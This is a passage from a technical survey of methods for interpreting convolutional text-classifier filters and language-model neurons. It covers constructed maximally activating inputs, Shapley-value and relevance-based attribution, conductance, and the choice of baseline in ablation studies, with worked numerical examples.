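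*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a survey by Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), warns that replicated sentences are often ungrammatical and that a unit may respond to the repetition itself. If repetition adds the same activation to all of a filter's candidates, their ranking stays the same, but a comparison with real text would still be affected. Na and colleagues make such a comparison when they call a filter interpretable if a repeated phrase activates it more than its top real sentences do. Over 90% of the filters pass this test in every layer and dataset. But a text that only repeats the phrase a filter responds to most should have a high mean activation even if the filter also responds to several other things, and a response to repetition would raise it further. A fairer test would also repeat random phrases from the corpus and check how often they activate the filter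 more than the top sentences do.

### The best possible n-gram

For a first-layer filter, one can compute which of all possible n-grams has the highest activation, including n-grams that nobody has ever written. Because word scores add up, the best word for one position doesn't depend on the words in the others, so one can score the whole vocabulary at each position and take the highest-scoring word. With 10,000 words and a filter three words wide, this takes 30,000 word scores, whereas trying every combination would mean testing a trillion n-grams.

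For each filter in their Elec network, Jacovi and colleagues compared the highest-scoring possible n-gram with the highest-scoring n-gram in real text. The n-gram from real text scored about 30% lower on average. The table shows five of the filters.

| Filter | Best natural n-gram | Activation | Best possible n-gram | Activation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | poorly designed junk | 7.31 | poorly displaying landfill | 10.28 | 29% |
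| 2 | a minor drawback | 6.11 | workstation high-quality drawback | 9.27 | 34% |
| 3 | still working perfect | 6.42 | saves delight invaluable | 9.00 | 29% |
| 5 | one little hitch | 5.72 | path delight everyday | 9.54 | 40% |
| 8 | a mediocre product | 6.91 | began mediocre product | 8.42 | 18% |

Some gap is inevitable because the corpus contains only a tiny fraction of all possible word combinations. The words themselves are more informative than the size of the gap. For filter 0, "poorly" leads both lists with a score of 5.47, and "landfill" is a similar complaint to "junk". Filter 2 seems to respond to mild criticism in real reviews, but its highest-scoring word in the second position is "high-quality", at 3.82 compared with 1.85 for "minor". Someone who saw only filter 5's constructed n-gram, "path delight everyday", would probably guess that the filter detects praise.

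Jacovi and colleagues base their explanation on max pooling. For filter 3, the word "crt" (an old type of screen) scores 2.10 as the first word of an n-gram, more than the 1.58 of "still". But reviewers rarely or never follow "crt" with two words that also score high, so n-grams that begin with it lose to others in the same review, and their activations never reach the classifier. Training changes a filter's weights only through the activations that max pooling passes on, so when "crt" scores too high in that position, it causes no error and training doesn't correct it. Jacovi and colleagues call such a score essentially random.

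"Random" is perhaps a little strong, because the score still depends on the word's vector and on weights that training fitted to other words. A word that resembles "still" should therefore score somewhat like "still", but that score isn't evidence that the filter learned anything about the word. A simple precaution is to list, next to each word in the constructed n-gram, how many times max pooling selected it in that position. If the count for "high-quality" in filter 2 is zero, readers can ignore its score of 3.82.

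Under max pooling, a single inserted n-gram can set a filter's pooled value. Adding "saves delight invaluable" to a complaint would raise the pooled value of filter 3 to at least 9.00, which is 2.58 above the best n-gram in the corpus. A few such insertions might flip the predicted label. Jacovi and colleagues mention this possibility but do not test it.

### Searching for words with gradients

Choosing the best word for each position separately works only if the activation is a sum over positions. In deeper networks, and in networks whose word vectors change with the context, the best second word depends on the first, so one has to search for a good combination. Research on image networks uses a search method called activation maximisation, which starts from a random image and computes the gradient of the unit's activation. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the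 pixels raises the activation most. The method changes the pixels slightly in that direction, then repeats the process many times.

Text resists this because words are discrete: there's no word slightly further along from "horse". Poerner and colleagues compared four ways around the problem. The first treats the word vectors like pixels and moves them freely, then replaces each one with the nearest real word. The results ended up far from any word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.)

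The other three ways give every position in the text one number per vocabulary word, and feed the network a mixture of all the word vectors in those proportions. If the numbers are free, they can become huge or negative, unlike anything in training. The softmax function turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, but then the best mixture may be a blend of many words, which again matches no real text. The method that worked, the Gumbel-softmax, adds noise and gradually sharpens the mixture:

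$$p_{v} = \frac{\exp\big((\log q_{v} + g_{v})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{w}\exp\big((\log q_{w} + g_{w})/\tau\big)}, \qquad g_{v} = -\log(-\log u_{v})$$

Here $q_v$ is the softmax share of word $v$ at one position, $u_v$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The noise makes each word rank first with probability equal to its share, so the search keeps trying alternatives. The temperature controls how evenly the mixture is spread across words. Without noise, three words with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 keep these shares at $\tau = 1$, but at $\tau = 0.1$ the shares become about 0.994, 0.006 and 0.0001. Gradually lowering $\tau$ lets the search start with blends of words, where gradients are informative, and end close to single words. The final text uses the word with the largest number at each position.

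Poerner and colleagues tested this on Imaginet, which is a recurrent rather than convolutional model. It reads image captions word by word with two networks that share their word vectors. One predicts the next word, and the other predicts visual features of the picture that the caption describes. They trained it on 566,435 captions, searched for the five-word text that most activated each of 160 randomly chosen output neurons, and did the same for groups of neurons in the hidden layers. They then compared these texts with the five-word runs from real captions that produced the highest activations. The Gumbel-softmax texts produced higher activations than the corpus texts in all four comparisons (two networks, two layers), each with p < 0.001. The other three methods weren't competitive.

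For one neuron in the visual network, the caption fragment with the highest activation (48.44) was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers". The search reached 64.46 with "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas" (the misspelling is in Imaginet's dictionary). Corpus examples make it difficult to separate the words a neuron responds to from words that are merely common. The constructed texts for the visual network rarely contain words such as "a" and "and", which suggests that they appeared in the corpus examples only because captions are full of them. But for the neuron that predicts "umbrella" as the next word, the search produced "campbell lawn raincoat under an", which begins oddly but keeps the natural ending "under an".

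The neuron that predicts "race" illustrates the problem of two concepts that seldom occur together. Its best caption fragment was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45, while the search found "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", with 13.32. Poerner and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to motorbike racing as well as horse racing. That's plausible, but the search chose the five words to maximise the activation together, so the text alone doesn't show how much "motocycles" adds. Replacing that word with a neutral one would show this. The statistical tests need similar caution. They compare activations, which the search is designed to maximise, so they show that the search works but not that its texts describe the neurons better.

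One-layer convolutional filters would be a useful check on such methods because the best n-gram for each filter is known exactly. If a search on filter 0 stopped well short of 10.28, its results for deeper filters would be less trustworthy.

### Free vectors and fluent prompts

Later work on language models dropped the requirement that the search produce a word. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) studied 924 neurons across BERT's 12 layers. For each neuron, they optimized an input vector for 5,000 steps without requiring it to match a word, then compared it with the vocabulary word that activated the neuron most. The vectors reached an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best words. The average cosine similarity between a vector and its nearest word was 0.124, which is lower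 than the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15) and far lower than that between "sofa" and "couch" (0.67).

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT don't encode words, but they got better results with groups of neurons. For each of 100 words, they found the 250 neurons it activated most relative to their maximum, then searched for a vector that activated the whole group. The nearest word to that vector was the original one in 67% of cases, but almost never when the groups had ten neurons.

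The result for groups of neurons shows that the search can recover a word when the right neurons are known. The result for single neurons is harder to interpret, because BERT never receives such vectors in use, and Baeumel and colleagues say the vectors may be adversarial inputs, which exploit quirks of the network. The difficulty is easy to see with a convolutional filter. Among all input vectors of a given norm, the one that points in the same direction as the filter's weights gets the highest activation, and doubling its norm doubles the activation, ignoring the bias. An unconstrained search therefore finds only the direction of the weights, and the activation it can reach has no upper limit.

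The second direction keeps real words and favours text that reads naturally. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, report that earlier attempts with the Gumbel-softmax had failed on BERT. They search among actual tokens (words or pieces of words) and score a prompt $t$ of $n$ tokens by

$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log q(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

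where $f(t)$ is the neuron's activation and $q$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. The second term penalises improbable text, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The search keeps eight prompts, one for each of eight values of $\lambda$. In each round, gradients pick out 512 promising replacements for every position, each prompt produces 32 variants with one token changed, and the best variant for each $\lambda$ survives.

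One neuron in the language model Pythia-12B responds to phrases like "for example" and "i.e.". In a search for text that strongly activates this neuron, "i.e. for example" activated it more than either phrase alone, and the misspelling "exmaple" also activated it. A corpus would rarely contain the combined phrase. But the maximum activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across 60 runs from different random starts. Since many unrelated prompts activate the neuron up to about 5, a single unlucky run could have led to a wrong description.

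*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) applied improved versions of this search to 205 sparse autoencoder features. On about 95% of them, the constructed text produced higher activations than the strongest corpus examples, even counting only text within a set range of fluency. The corpus examples suggested that one feature responded to recent celebrities, but the search got higher activations with famous people from the past. The fluency range is generous, allowing an average penalty term of up to 9. Thompson and colleagues measured 3.7 for short extracts of ordinary text and treat values below 6 as normal, though the comparison is rough because the two groups used different language models.

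Making constructed text more fluent may not make it easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues combined a search that builds prompts token by token with one that swaps tokens, and tested the combination on features of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Adding a fluency penalty to an older search lowered the activations, and three raters who judged 60 features didn't find the prompts easier to interpret. Without the penalty, the older search's prompts tended to get better ratings when their activations were higher (a correlation of 0.645), and most of those that activated a feature more strongly than the best corpus example were easy to interpret. However, the raters saw a description and corpus examples for each feature next to the prompts, so their ratings show whether a prompt matches what the corpus already suggests, but are less informative about prompts that reveal something new.

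### Inputs outside the training data

All of these methods are open to the objection that training fits a network to natural text, so its response to anything else may be an accident. The scores of "crt" and "high-quality" are clear examples. Sajjad and colleagues also note that generated texts are often nonsensical and hard to analyse on their own.

Words such as "rude" and "staff" often appear together in natural text, which makes it hard to tell which of them drives a filter. Constructed text can separate them. If a researcher changes one word and keeps the rest of the text fixed, any change in the filter's activation must come from that word. Cardoso and colleagues cite evidence that methods based on correlation can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. This kind of intervention establishes a certain link between the input and the activation, although the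 label given to the filter can still be misleading.

The objection is more serious for some filters than others, depending on their input. A first-layer filter with fixed word vectors responds only to the current n-gram, so "still working perfect" scores 6.42 whether it appears in a review, in a replicated text or on its own. Real n-grams in an artificial text are therefore ordinary inputs for that filter, and only those spanning the joins are new. An n-gram assembled from the best word for each position is also new to the filter as a whole. In a deep network, a filter may cover most of a sentence, so even a common phrase becomes an unusual input after ten repetitions.

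The reply also covers only part of the question. The neuron's strong activation on "i.e. for example" shows how it combines two cues, but not what activates it in ordinary text, where the two seldom appear together. In a review classifier, an activation that no review produces can't explain any review's label.

Changing one word in a real review avoids much of the trouble. One can take reviews that contain "rude staff", replace "staff" with "music" or "rude" with "friendly", and record the change in activation for each replacement. The sentences stay close to the training data, and each comparison still isolates one word. One can also check the few reviews in the corpus that contain "rude" without "staff". If the filter is active on "rude" alone in constructed text but inactive on those reviews, the constructed text was probably too far from the training data to be a reliable guide.

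## Dividing a prediction among the filters

Constructed text helps establish what a filter responds to, but not how far the filter moves the prediction for a particular review. In a network with a linear output layer, multiplying a filter's pooled value by its margin weight gives that filter's exact share of the margin. For the first positive review in the invented three-filter network, the shares were +6.00 for A, −0.75 for B and +1.20 for C.

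These raw shares use a baseline of zero, which is a filter's pooled value when no n-gram in the text has a positive activation. Some filters, like C, never have a pooled value of zero, so finding what is special about this review requires comparing each filter's value with its usual value instead.

### Shapley values with an average baseline

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. Here the players are filters and the payoff is the margin. All filters start at their average pooled values, which stand for "no information from this filter". One then switches them, one at a time, to their actual values for the review and notes how much the margin changes at each switch. A filter's Shapley value is its average change over all the orders in which the filters could be switched:

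$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[m(S \cup \{j\}) - m(S)\big]$$

$M$ is the number of filters, $S$ is a set of filters already switched, and $m(S)$ is the margin with those filters at their actual values and the rest at their averages. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the filters in $S$ come before filter $j$.

In a linear layer the order makes no difference. Switching filter $j$ replaces $v_j \bar p_j$ with $v_j p_j$, where $\bar p_j$ is the average, and leaves every other term alone. All the differences in brackets are therefore equal, the fractions add up to 1, and the formula shrinks to

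$$\phi_j = v_j\,(p_j - \bar p_j)$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017) give this result for linear models in general in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They list the layer's constant as the starting value, but the shares add up to the output only if the starting value is the output at the average values. In the invented network, the averages are 1.5 for A, 1.75 for B and 5.5 for C, so the starting margin is 3.0 − 2.625 + 1.1 = 1.475.

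| First positive review | Pooled value | Average | Raw share | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 3.0 | 1.5 | +6.00 | +3.000 |
| Filter B | 0.5 | 1.75 | −0.75 | +1.875 |
| Filter C | 6.0 | 5.5 | +1.20 | +0.100 |
| Starting value | | | 0 | 1.475 |
| Margin | | | 6.45 | 6.45 |

C's share almost disappears, as it should for a filter that hardly separates one review from another. B's share changes sign. B has a negative margin weight, so it can only lower the margin, and it lowers this one by 0.75. It lowers the margin of an average review by 2.625, so its Shapley value here is +1.875. Both numbers are correct, but the positive value means only that B responded less than usual to this review, not that it detected praise. A's share changes sign for the same reason in the first negative review, where its raw share is +1.00 and its Shapley value is −2.00.

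The result also depends on which reviews go into the average. B's share of the first review is +0.375 when measured against the two positive reviews alone and +3.375 when measured against the two negative ones. A Shapley value is therefore hard to interpret without its reference set.

The shares also depend on which outcome is being divided. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives separate expressions for log-odds (which correspond to the margin), probabilities and yes-or-no decisions. If the outcome in the example is the probability of the positive label, the shares are about 0.100 for A, 0.079 for B and 0.006 for C. The order now matters, as switching A first raises the probability by 0.175, while switching it last raises it by only 0.029 because the probability is already close to 1. Averaging over orders is only needed when a filter's effect depends on the order in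 this way.

When filters tend to be active together, the division also depends on how absent filters are treated. Lundberg and Lee define an absent input by what the present inputs predict about it, then assume independence to make the calculation feasible. Filters that read the same text are seldom independent. Suppose two filters always have identical pooled values, but the first has a margin weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0. If each absent filter is replaced by its own average, the second gets no credit. If absent filters are instead predicted from present ones (the conditional version), each gets half the credit, because either filter's value determines the whole margin. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes this effect in general and notes that some researchers want it, since an unused input can carry information about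 a used one. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) finds that it can feel unnatural.

The first version seems clearly better for filters because the aim is to measure what the output layer does with each filter, and this output layer ignores the second filter. The simple formula also still applies to the first version. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) gives it as weight times distance from the mean, while the number of calculations needed for the exact conditional version grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

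### CNN SHAP

Zhao and colleagues applied Shapley values to filters in a method they call CNN SHAP. Their network had 50 filters each of widths one, two and three, with fixed word vectors of 100 numbers, and they trained it on 50,000 Amazon electronics reviews. They treat the 150 pooled values as the inputs to be explained and assign each filter's score to the n-gram that max pooling selected. Every score therefore belongs to an n-gram in the review. This is an advantage over methods that switch vocabulary words on and off, which can give a high score to a word the review doesn't contain.

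There are $2^{150}$ sets of filters, far too many to try, so the scores are estimated with kernel SHAP, a method by Lundberg and Lee. Kernel SHAP samples some of the sets, replaces the absent filters' activations with typical values, records the network's output for each set, and fits a weighted linear regression. The regression coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. A common default for $M$ filters is to sample $2M + 2^{11}$ sets, which is 2,348 for 150 filters.

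The sampling was probably unnecessary here. The network ends in a linear layer followed by the conversion to a probability. One filter gets a score of 1.192, and no filter can change a probability by more than 1, so the scores must be on the scale of the margin, where filter $j$'s exact score is $v_j(p_j - \bar p_j)$. Kernel SHAP is more useful for networks with a hidden layer, because it needs only the outputs and so works with any layers after the filters.

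Filter 86 got the score of 1.192 when it selected "no problems" in a positive review. In another review, it selected "never disconnect" and got −0.206, which put the phrase tenth in a list of negative n-grams. In context the phrase is hardly a complaint, since the reviewer is confident that "they will never disconnect me". If filter 86 has a positive margin weight, "never disconnect" can't have lowered the margin. Its contribution was positive or zero, and the score is negative because that contribution was 0.206 below the filter's average. This is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues don't print the weight or the pooled values. However, few other explanations are possible with a linear layer, because the pooled value has to be above its average in one of these reviews and below it in the other.

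Filter 25 is similarly puzzling in that second review, where its score of +0.289 for "complained" puts the word among the positive n-grams. Filter 25 could be a positive filter that selected an odd word, or a negative filter that was less active than usual. Printing the margin weight and the raw share next to each score would distinguish the two cases.

Near-identical filters raise a different problem because they split the score for a single phrase. In a review that begins "i am extremely pleased with this tv", seven of the ten highest scores belong to overlapping pieces of the same phrase, and the highest of the seven is only 0.666. Zhao and colleagues first add up the scores of identical n-grams, which gives 1.482 for the four filters that selected "extremely pleased". They then merge overlapping n-grams, again by summing, which gives "am extremely pleased with" a score of 3.749. They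 report that summing worked better than keeping the maximum.

Summing is the right choice for a phrase because the total then doesn't depend on how many filters respond to it. If A were split into two identical copies, each would get +1.5 in the first review, and the sum would still be +3.0. However, B would now rank first among single filters, with +1.875.

Merging can also join phrases that make separate points. The second-highest merged phrase in the same review, "beautiful colors easy set up", has a score of 1.637. It combines praise for the picture with praise for the installation, apparently because one filter selected "beautiful colors easy" and others selected "easy set up". Adjacent phrases can therefore outrank a single stronger one when merged, and their combined score can't be attributed to any one filter.

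Zhao and colleagues judge their scores by whether the top n-grams read like praise or complaints. They do not test whether removing a filter changes the margin by the predicted amount. On a linear layer, replacing one pooled value with its average must change the margin by exactly that filter's Shapley value, so this test would mainly catch estimation errors. Zhao and colleagues also rank phrases by their average rank over many reviews, which is a way to make scores comparable across texts.

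### Hidden layers and local linear models

With a hidden layer between the pooled values and the output, there is no longer one margin weight per filter. If the hidden units use the ReLU, however, each of them is either off, and contributes nothing, or on, and passes on a weighted sum. Among all the reviews that switch the same units on, the whole output layer is linear:

$$m = \sum_j w_j^{(r)}\,p_j + b^{(r)}$$

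Here $r$ is the region, the set of reviews that share the same pattern of on and off units. In *Self-interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Zhao, Singh and colleagues (2021) use these local weights to measure each filter's importance.

A layer of $k$ hidden units can have up to $2^k$ regions, which is over a billion for their 30 units. On 20,000 Yelp training reviews, their network with 150 filters had 621 regions. They then added a penalty on large weights during training. A small penalty reduced the number of regions to 25, and a larger one reduced it to six. The network with six regions had an accuracy of 90.67% on 10,000 test reviews, compared with 90.7% without any penalty. Three of the six regions contained a single test review each. They merged all six into one because the local weights in the other three followed much the same pattern. Finally, they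 trained a network with no hidden layer, which reached 90.84%.

For this task, the hidden layer did not measurably improve accuracy, and leaving it out would have been simpler and allowed the margin to be split exactly. This result comes from one dataset with two clear-cut classes, but training a linear version for comparison takes little compute.

The local weight is a narrower measure than the raw share. It is how much the margin would change if a filter's pooled value rose by one, and it is the same for every review in the region, even those where the filter responds to nothing. In the largest region, filter 36 had the highest positive weight. In the five reviews with the highest predicted scores, it selected "seasonal", "night", "week", "evening" and "specials". The weight shows that a stronger response to such words would favour a positive prediction, but without the pooled values we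 can't tell whether the words affected any of these predictions.

A filter's share is its local weight times its pooled value, and the shares plus the local constant $b^{(r)}$ add up to the margin. Comparing a filter with its average value is less reliable, because setting it to that average may switch a hidden unit on or off. The review then moves to another region with different weights, and the local weight times the difference from the average no longer gives the actual change in the margin.

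### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the score of one class and passes it backwards through the network, so that every layer receives the same total. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, spell out the rules for a network of Kim's type. With a linear output layer, filter $j$ receives

$$R_j = \frac{z_j}{\sum_i z_i}\,s_k, \qquad z_j = W_{kj}\,p_j + \frac{\beta_k}{F}$$

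where $F$ is the number of filters. (They add a small term that keeps the denominator away from zero.) The denominator is equal to the class score $s_k$, so what remains is the raw share plus an equal part of the constant. The equal parts are the price of making the total come out right. Even a filter with a pooled value of zero gets one.

Max pooling then passes all of a filter's relevance to the n-gram it selected. Each word in the n-gram gets a share in proportion to its score in the activation, again with an equal part of the bias added. If the Elec filter that scores "'m not pleased" at 2.59, −3.40 and 5.05 has a relevance of 2.0 for the positive class, then, leaving the bias aside, "'m" gets +1.22, "not" gets −1.60 and "pleased" gets +2.38. The method can therefore trace a filter's effect to individual words, even when words in the same n-gram have opposite effects.

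The evidence for layer-wise relevance propagation concerns words rather than filters. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) used a network with 800 filters to sort newsgroup posts into twenty topics. They deleted up to 50 words from each post by setting the word vectors to zero. On posts the network had classified correctly, deleting the most relevant words first reduced accuracy faster than deleting words in the order given by sensitivity analysis, which scores a word by the squared gradient of the class score. On posts it had misclassified, deleting the words with the lowest relevance for the true topic first raised accuracy.

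Sensitivity analysis was at a disadvantage in that second test because its scores are squared, so they can't be negative and can't distinguish words that count for a topic from words that count against it. It would be even less suitable for filters, because in a linear layer it assigns filter $j$ the value $W_{kj}^2$ in every text, even when the filter is inactive. In the 2017 experiments, the two methods agreed on the most relevant word in 81.9% of posts, but on the top four words in only 4.0%.

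Relevance propagation explains each class score in isolation, which also matters when there are many classes. A filter that raises all twenty topic scores by the same amount gets a large relevance for each, but doesn't change which topic scores highest. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, correct for this by subtracting the filter's average contribution across all classes. With two classes, using the margin has the same effect.

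### Conductance

Suppose that a hidden layer makes the margin rise with a filter's pooled value until the value reaches 1, and stay flat after that. At a pooled value of 2 the gradient is zero, so multiplying gradient and value gives the filter no share, although the margin would fall if the filter were silent. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed conductance for cases like this. It builds up the input gradually from a baseline, which for text can be word vectors of all zeros, and adds up the filter's effect along the way:

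$$\text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial p_j}\,\frac{d p_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the full text). At each small step, one multiplies the current gradient by the change in the pooled value, then sums over the steps. In the example, only the steps up to a pooled value of 1 count, so the filter gets the full effect. The conductances of all filters in a layer add up to the difference in output between the text and the baseline. Dhamdhere and colleagues found their original formula slow to compute because it goes through every number in the input. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced the shorter form above and proved that the two are equivalent.

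In a one-layer text network, multiplying all the word vectors by $\alpha$ multiplies every activation of a filter by $\alpha$, apart from the bias, so max pooling selects the same n-gram along the whole path. With a linear output layer, conductance reduces to $v_j$ times the change in the pooled value from the baseline to the input. At the baseline every n-gram's activation is just the bias, so the pooled value there is the filter's bias, or zero if the bias is negative. Conductance is therefore the same simple product with a third choice of baseline, alongside zero and the average.

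Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on a sentiment network with 256 filters, three to six words wide, followed by a hidden layer of ten units. For 100 film-review sentences, they compared several measures with the change in score after removing each filter individually. On average, conductance correlated with this change at 0.88, the activation alone at 0.19, and gradient times activation at 0.99. An older measure, internal influence, averages the gradients along the path without multiplying by the change in the filter's activation. Its correlation was −0.43, so it tended to rank filters in reverse order.

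The poor result for activation makes sense, since a pooled value is never negative while a filter's effect often is. Dhamdhere and colleagues call the 0.99 partly an artefact, because removing a single filter is nearly the same as taking a gradient. The figure probably also reflects that removing one filter out of 256 rarely switched any of the ten hidden units on or off. Consistent with this, although a hidden layer allows a filter's effect to change sign between texts, they found that very few filters had a positive conductance in some of about 4,000 sentences and a negative one in others. A single signed weight per filter might therefore have described most of them fairly well.

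Shrikumar and colleagues compared the measures on a network that recognises handwritten digits, this time removing the most active tenth of a layer's units together. In the second convolutional layer, the sum of the conductances differed from the actual change in output by about 256 on average, gradient times difference from baseline by 255, and DeepLIFT by 146. DeepLIFT is a faster method that compares activations with a reference and applies set rules at each layer, but its scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function. The experiment used images, and the ranking of methods may well be different for text.

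### When the methods disagree

The methods give different results even on a very small example. Suppose two filters, D and E, have pooled values $p_D = 3$ and $p_E = 2$ and feed a single hidden unit that computes $\max(0,\ p_D + p_E - 4)$. The output is the value of this unit, 1. The table uses a baseline of zero throughout and assumes the filters have no bias.

| Method | D | E | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
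| Local weight | 1 | 1 | not a split |
| Gradient × pooled value | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Relevance propagation | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Conductance | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The methods divide the output differently because the −4 belongs to neither filter and each method handles it in its own way. Gradient times value leaves it out, so the shares add up to five times the output. Relevance propagation subtracts 2 from each filter's share, which happens to reduce E's share to zero. Along the conductance path, the unit stays off until both pooled values reach 80% of their final size, so only the last fifth of each counts. For the Shapley value, only the second filter added raises the output, by 1, and each filter comes second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2. Removing either filter alone would lower the output from 1 to 0, so one-at-a-time removal would assign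 the whole output to each of them.

Without the −4, every method that divides the output gives 3 and 2. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that relevance propagation and gradient times input give the same result on ReLU networks without bias terms. Shapley values can still differ on these networks. If the hidden unit computes $\max(0,\ p_D - p_E)$, the other methods give +3 and −2, while the Shapley values are +2 and −1, because E lowers the output only when it is added after D.

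Real networks fall somewhere between these cases. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that no method is free of assumptions and that a study should state its baseline, its path and its definition of an absent input. The choice of method for a filter in a text classifier should depend on the question. The local weight shows what a slightly higher activation would do, and the raw share or conductance shows how the margin builds up from an empty text. A Shapley value with average baselines shows how the review differs from a typical one. In a network with a hidden layer, none of these is a safe substitute for switching the filter off and measuring the result. Even in the two-filter example, every split that adds up to the output understates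 the effect of removing E.

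## Removing filters and measuring what changes

Ablation measures a filter's effect by replacing its value with a baseline value, leaving the other filters as they are, and recording how the output changes. The calculation is simple, but the result depends on the baseline value, which other filters remain, and whether the network is retrained afterwards.

### Running an ablation

Ablation takes little compute in a one-layer network because the filters have to run only once. One stores their pooled values for the training texts and for a set of held-out texts not used in training. Each test then reruns only the output layer, with one stored value replaced. If the replacement value is an average, it should come from the training texts, so that the held-out texts are used only to measure the effect. Ablating a filter in a deeper layer takes more compute because one has to replace its activation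 at every position and rerun all the later layers.

With a linear output layer, the change in the margin from removing a filter can be calculated without ablation. It equals the filter's raw share if the baseline is zero, and its Shapley value if the baseline is the average. Ablation does give new information about accuracy, groups of filters, and networks with hidden layers.

Accuracy can hide changes that cancel out, so it helps to count the changed labels too. If removing a filter changes 12 labels out of 1,000, seven from correct to incorrect and five from incorrect to correct, accuracy falls by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, discuss the same choice between comparing an ablated model's predictions with the correct labels and comparing them with the original model's predictions. Removing a filter that only adds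 noise to the margins may change many predictions even though the filter doesn't help accuracy.

To interpret the drop in accuracy after removing filters, researchers need a control, such as the drop after removing the same number of randomly chosen filters. Jacovi and colleagues found that one filter can detect several kinds of phrase, so removing a filter measures their combined effect, whereas applying a purity threshold discards only the filter's low values.

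### Zero, the average and other baselines

The earlier test on the invented three-filter network used a baseline of zero. The table adds three other baselines and gives the accuracy that remains after each removal. (The averages come from the same four reviews, because the example has no others.)

| Replacement value | Without A | Without B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 75% | 50% | 100% |
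| The filter's average | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Its value in a random review | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| The best constant | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With zero, B looks like the most important filter. With the average, B costs nothing and A comes first.

The ranking flips because B lowers the margin by 2.625 on average. Setting B to zero removes this average effect along with B's variation between reviews, so both negative reviews end up with positive margins. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, explains that zero ablation removes both a component's average and its variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. In a linear output layer, setting B to zero and then lowering the constant $\beta$ by 2.625 gives the same margins as setting B to its average. The 50 points that B seemed to be worth therefore came from a constant offset that a change in $\beta$ could supply.

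Removing filter A lowers accuracy by 25 points with either baseline, but the network mislabels a different review each time. Setting A to zero lowers the second positive review's score to −0.50, while setting it to its average of 1.5 raises the second negative review's score to +0.25.

The third row uses resampling, which replaces the filter's value with its value from another text. Over all 16 pairings of the four reviews (including each review with itself), A and B tie.

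Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes what the component knew about this particular input. Spoofing inserts something misleading, such as a value that belongs to a different input. Setting B to zero on a complaint is a clear case of spoofing, because it makes the review look as if it contained no complaints. To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which searches for the constant that does the least harm:

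$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\ \mathcal{L}\big(M(x;a),\ M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the network's normal output on text $x$, $M(x;a)$ is its output with the filter fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that grows with the mismatch between the two outputs. The constant $a$ is the same for every text, so it carries no information about any of them. Random replacement values can't have a lower expected loss than the best constant, because their expected loss is an average of the losses of constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

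The last row of the table uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With this loss, the best constants are about 0.95 for A and 2.31 for B, and no removal changes a label. Removing A still leaves the largest loss, at 0.079, followed by B at 0.047 and C at less than 0.001.

Li and Janson also show that the average is the best constant when everything after the component is linear and the loss is the squared error. Both conditions hold for the margin of a one-layer text network, so the average is a good default there. Probabilities and labels aren't linear in the pooled value, which is why A's best constant in the table isn't 1.5.

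The differences can be large in real models. Li and Janson removed single components of GPT-2-small, an early language model, while it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from replacing the component's output with zero, 17.7% of the loss from resampling it and 33.0% of the loss from replacing it with its average. So most of the damage that the older methods measured came from the replacement value.

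The choice of replacement value sometimes makes less difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports removing five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between words, from a Llama model. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell by 40.6 points when the heads' outputs were replaced with zero and by 36.3 points when they were replaced with their average. Removing five random heads lowered accuracy by about 6 points. The replacement value may have mattered less for these five heads than it would for components with weaker effects. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value and repeats its main experiments with averages, a check that takes almost no extra work for text filters.

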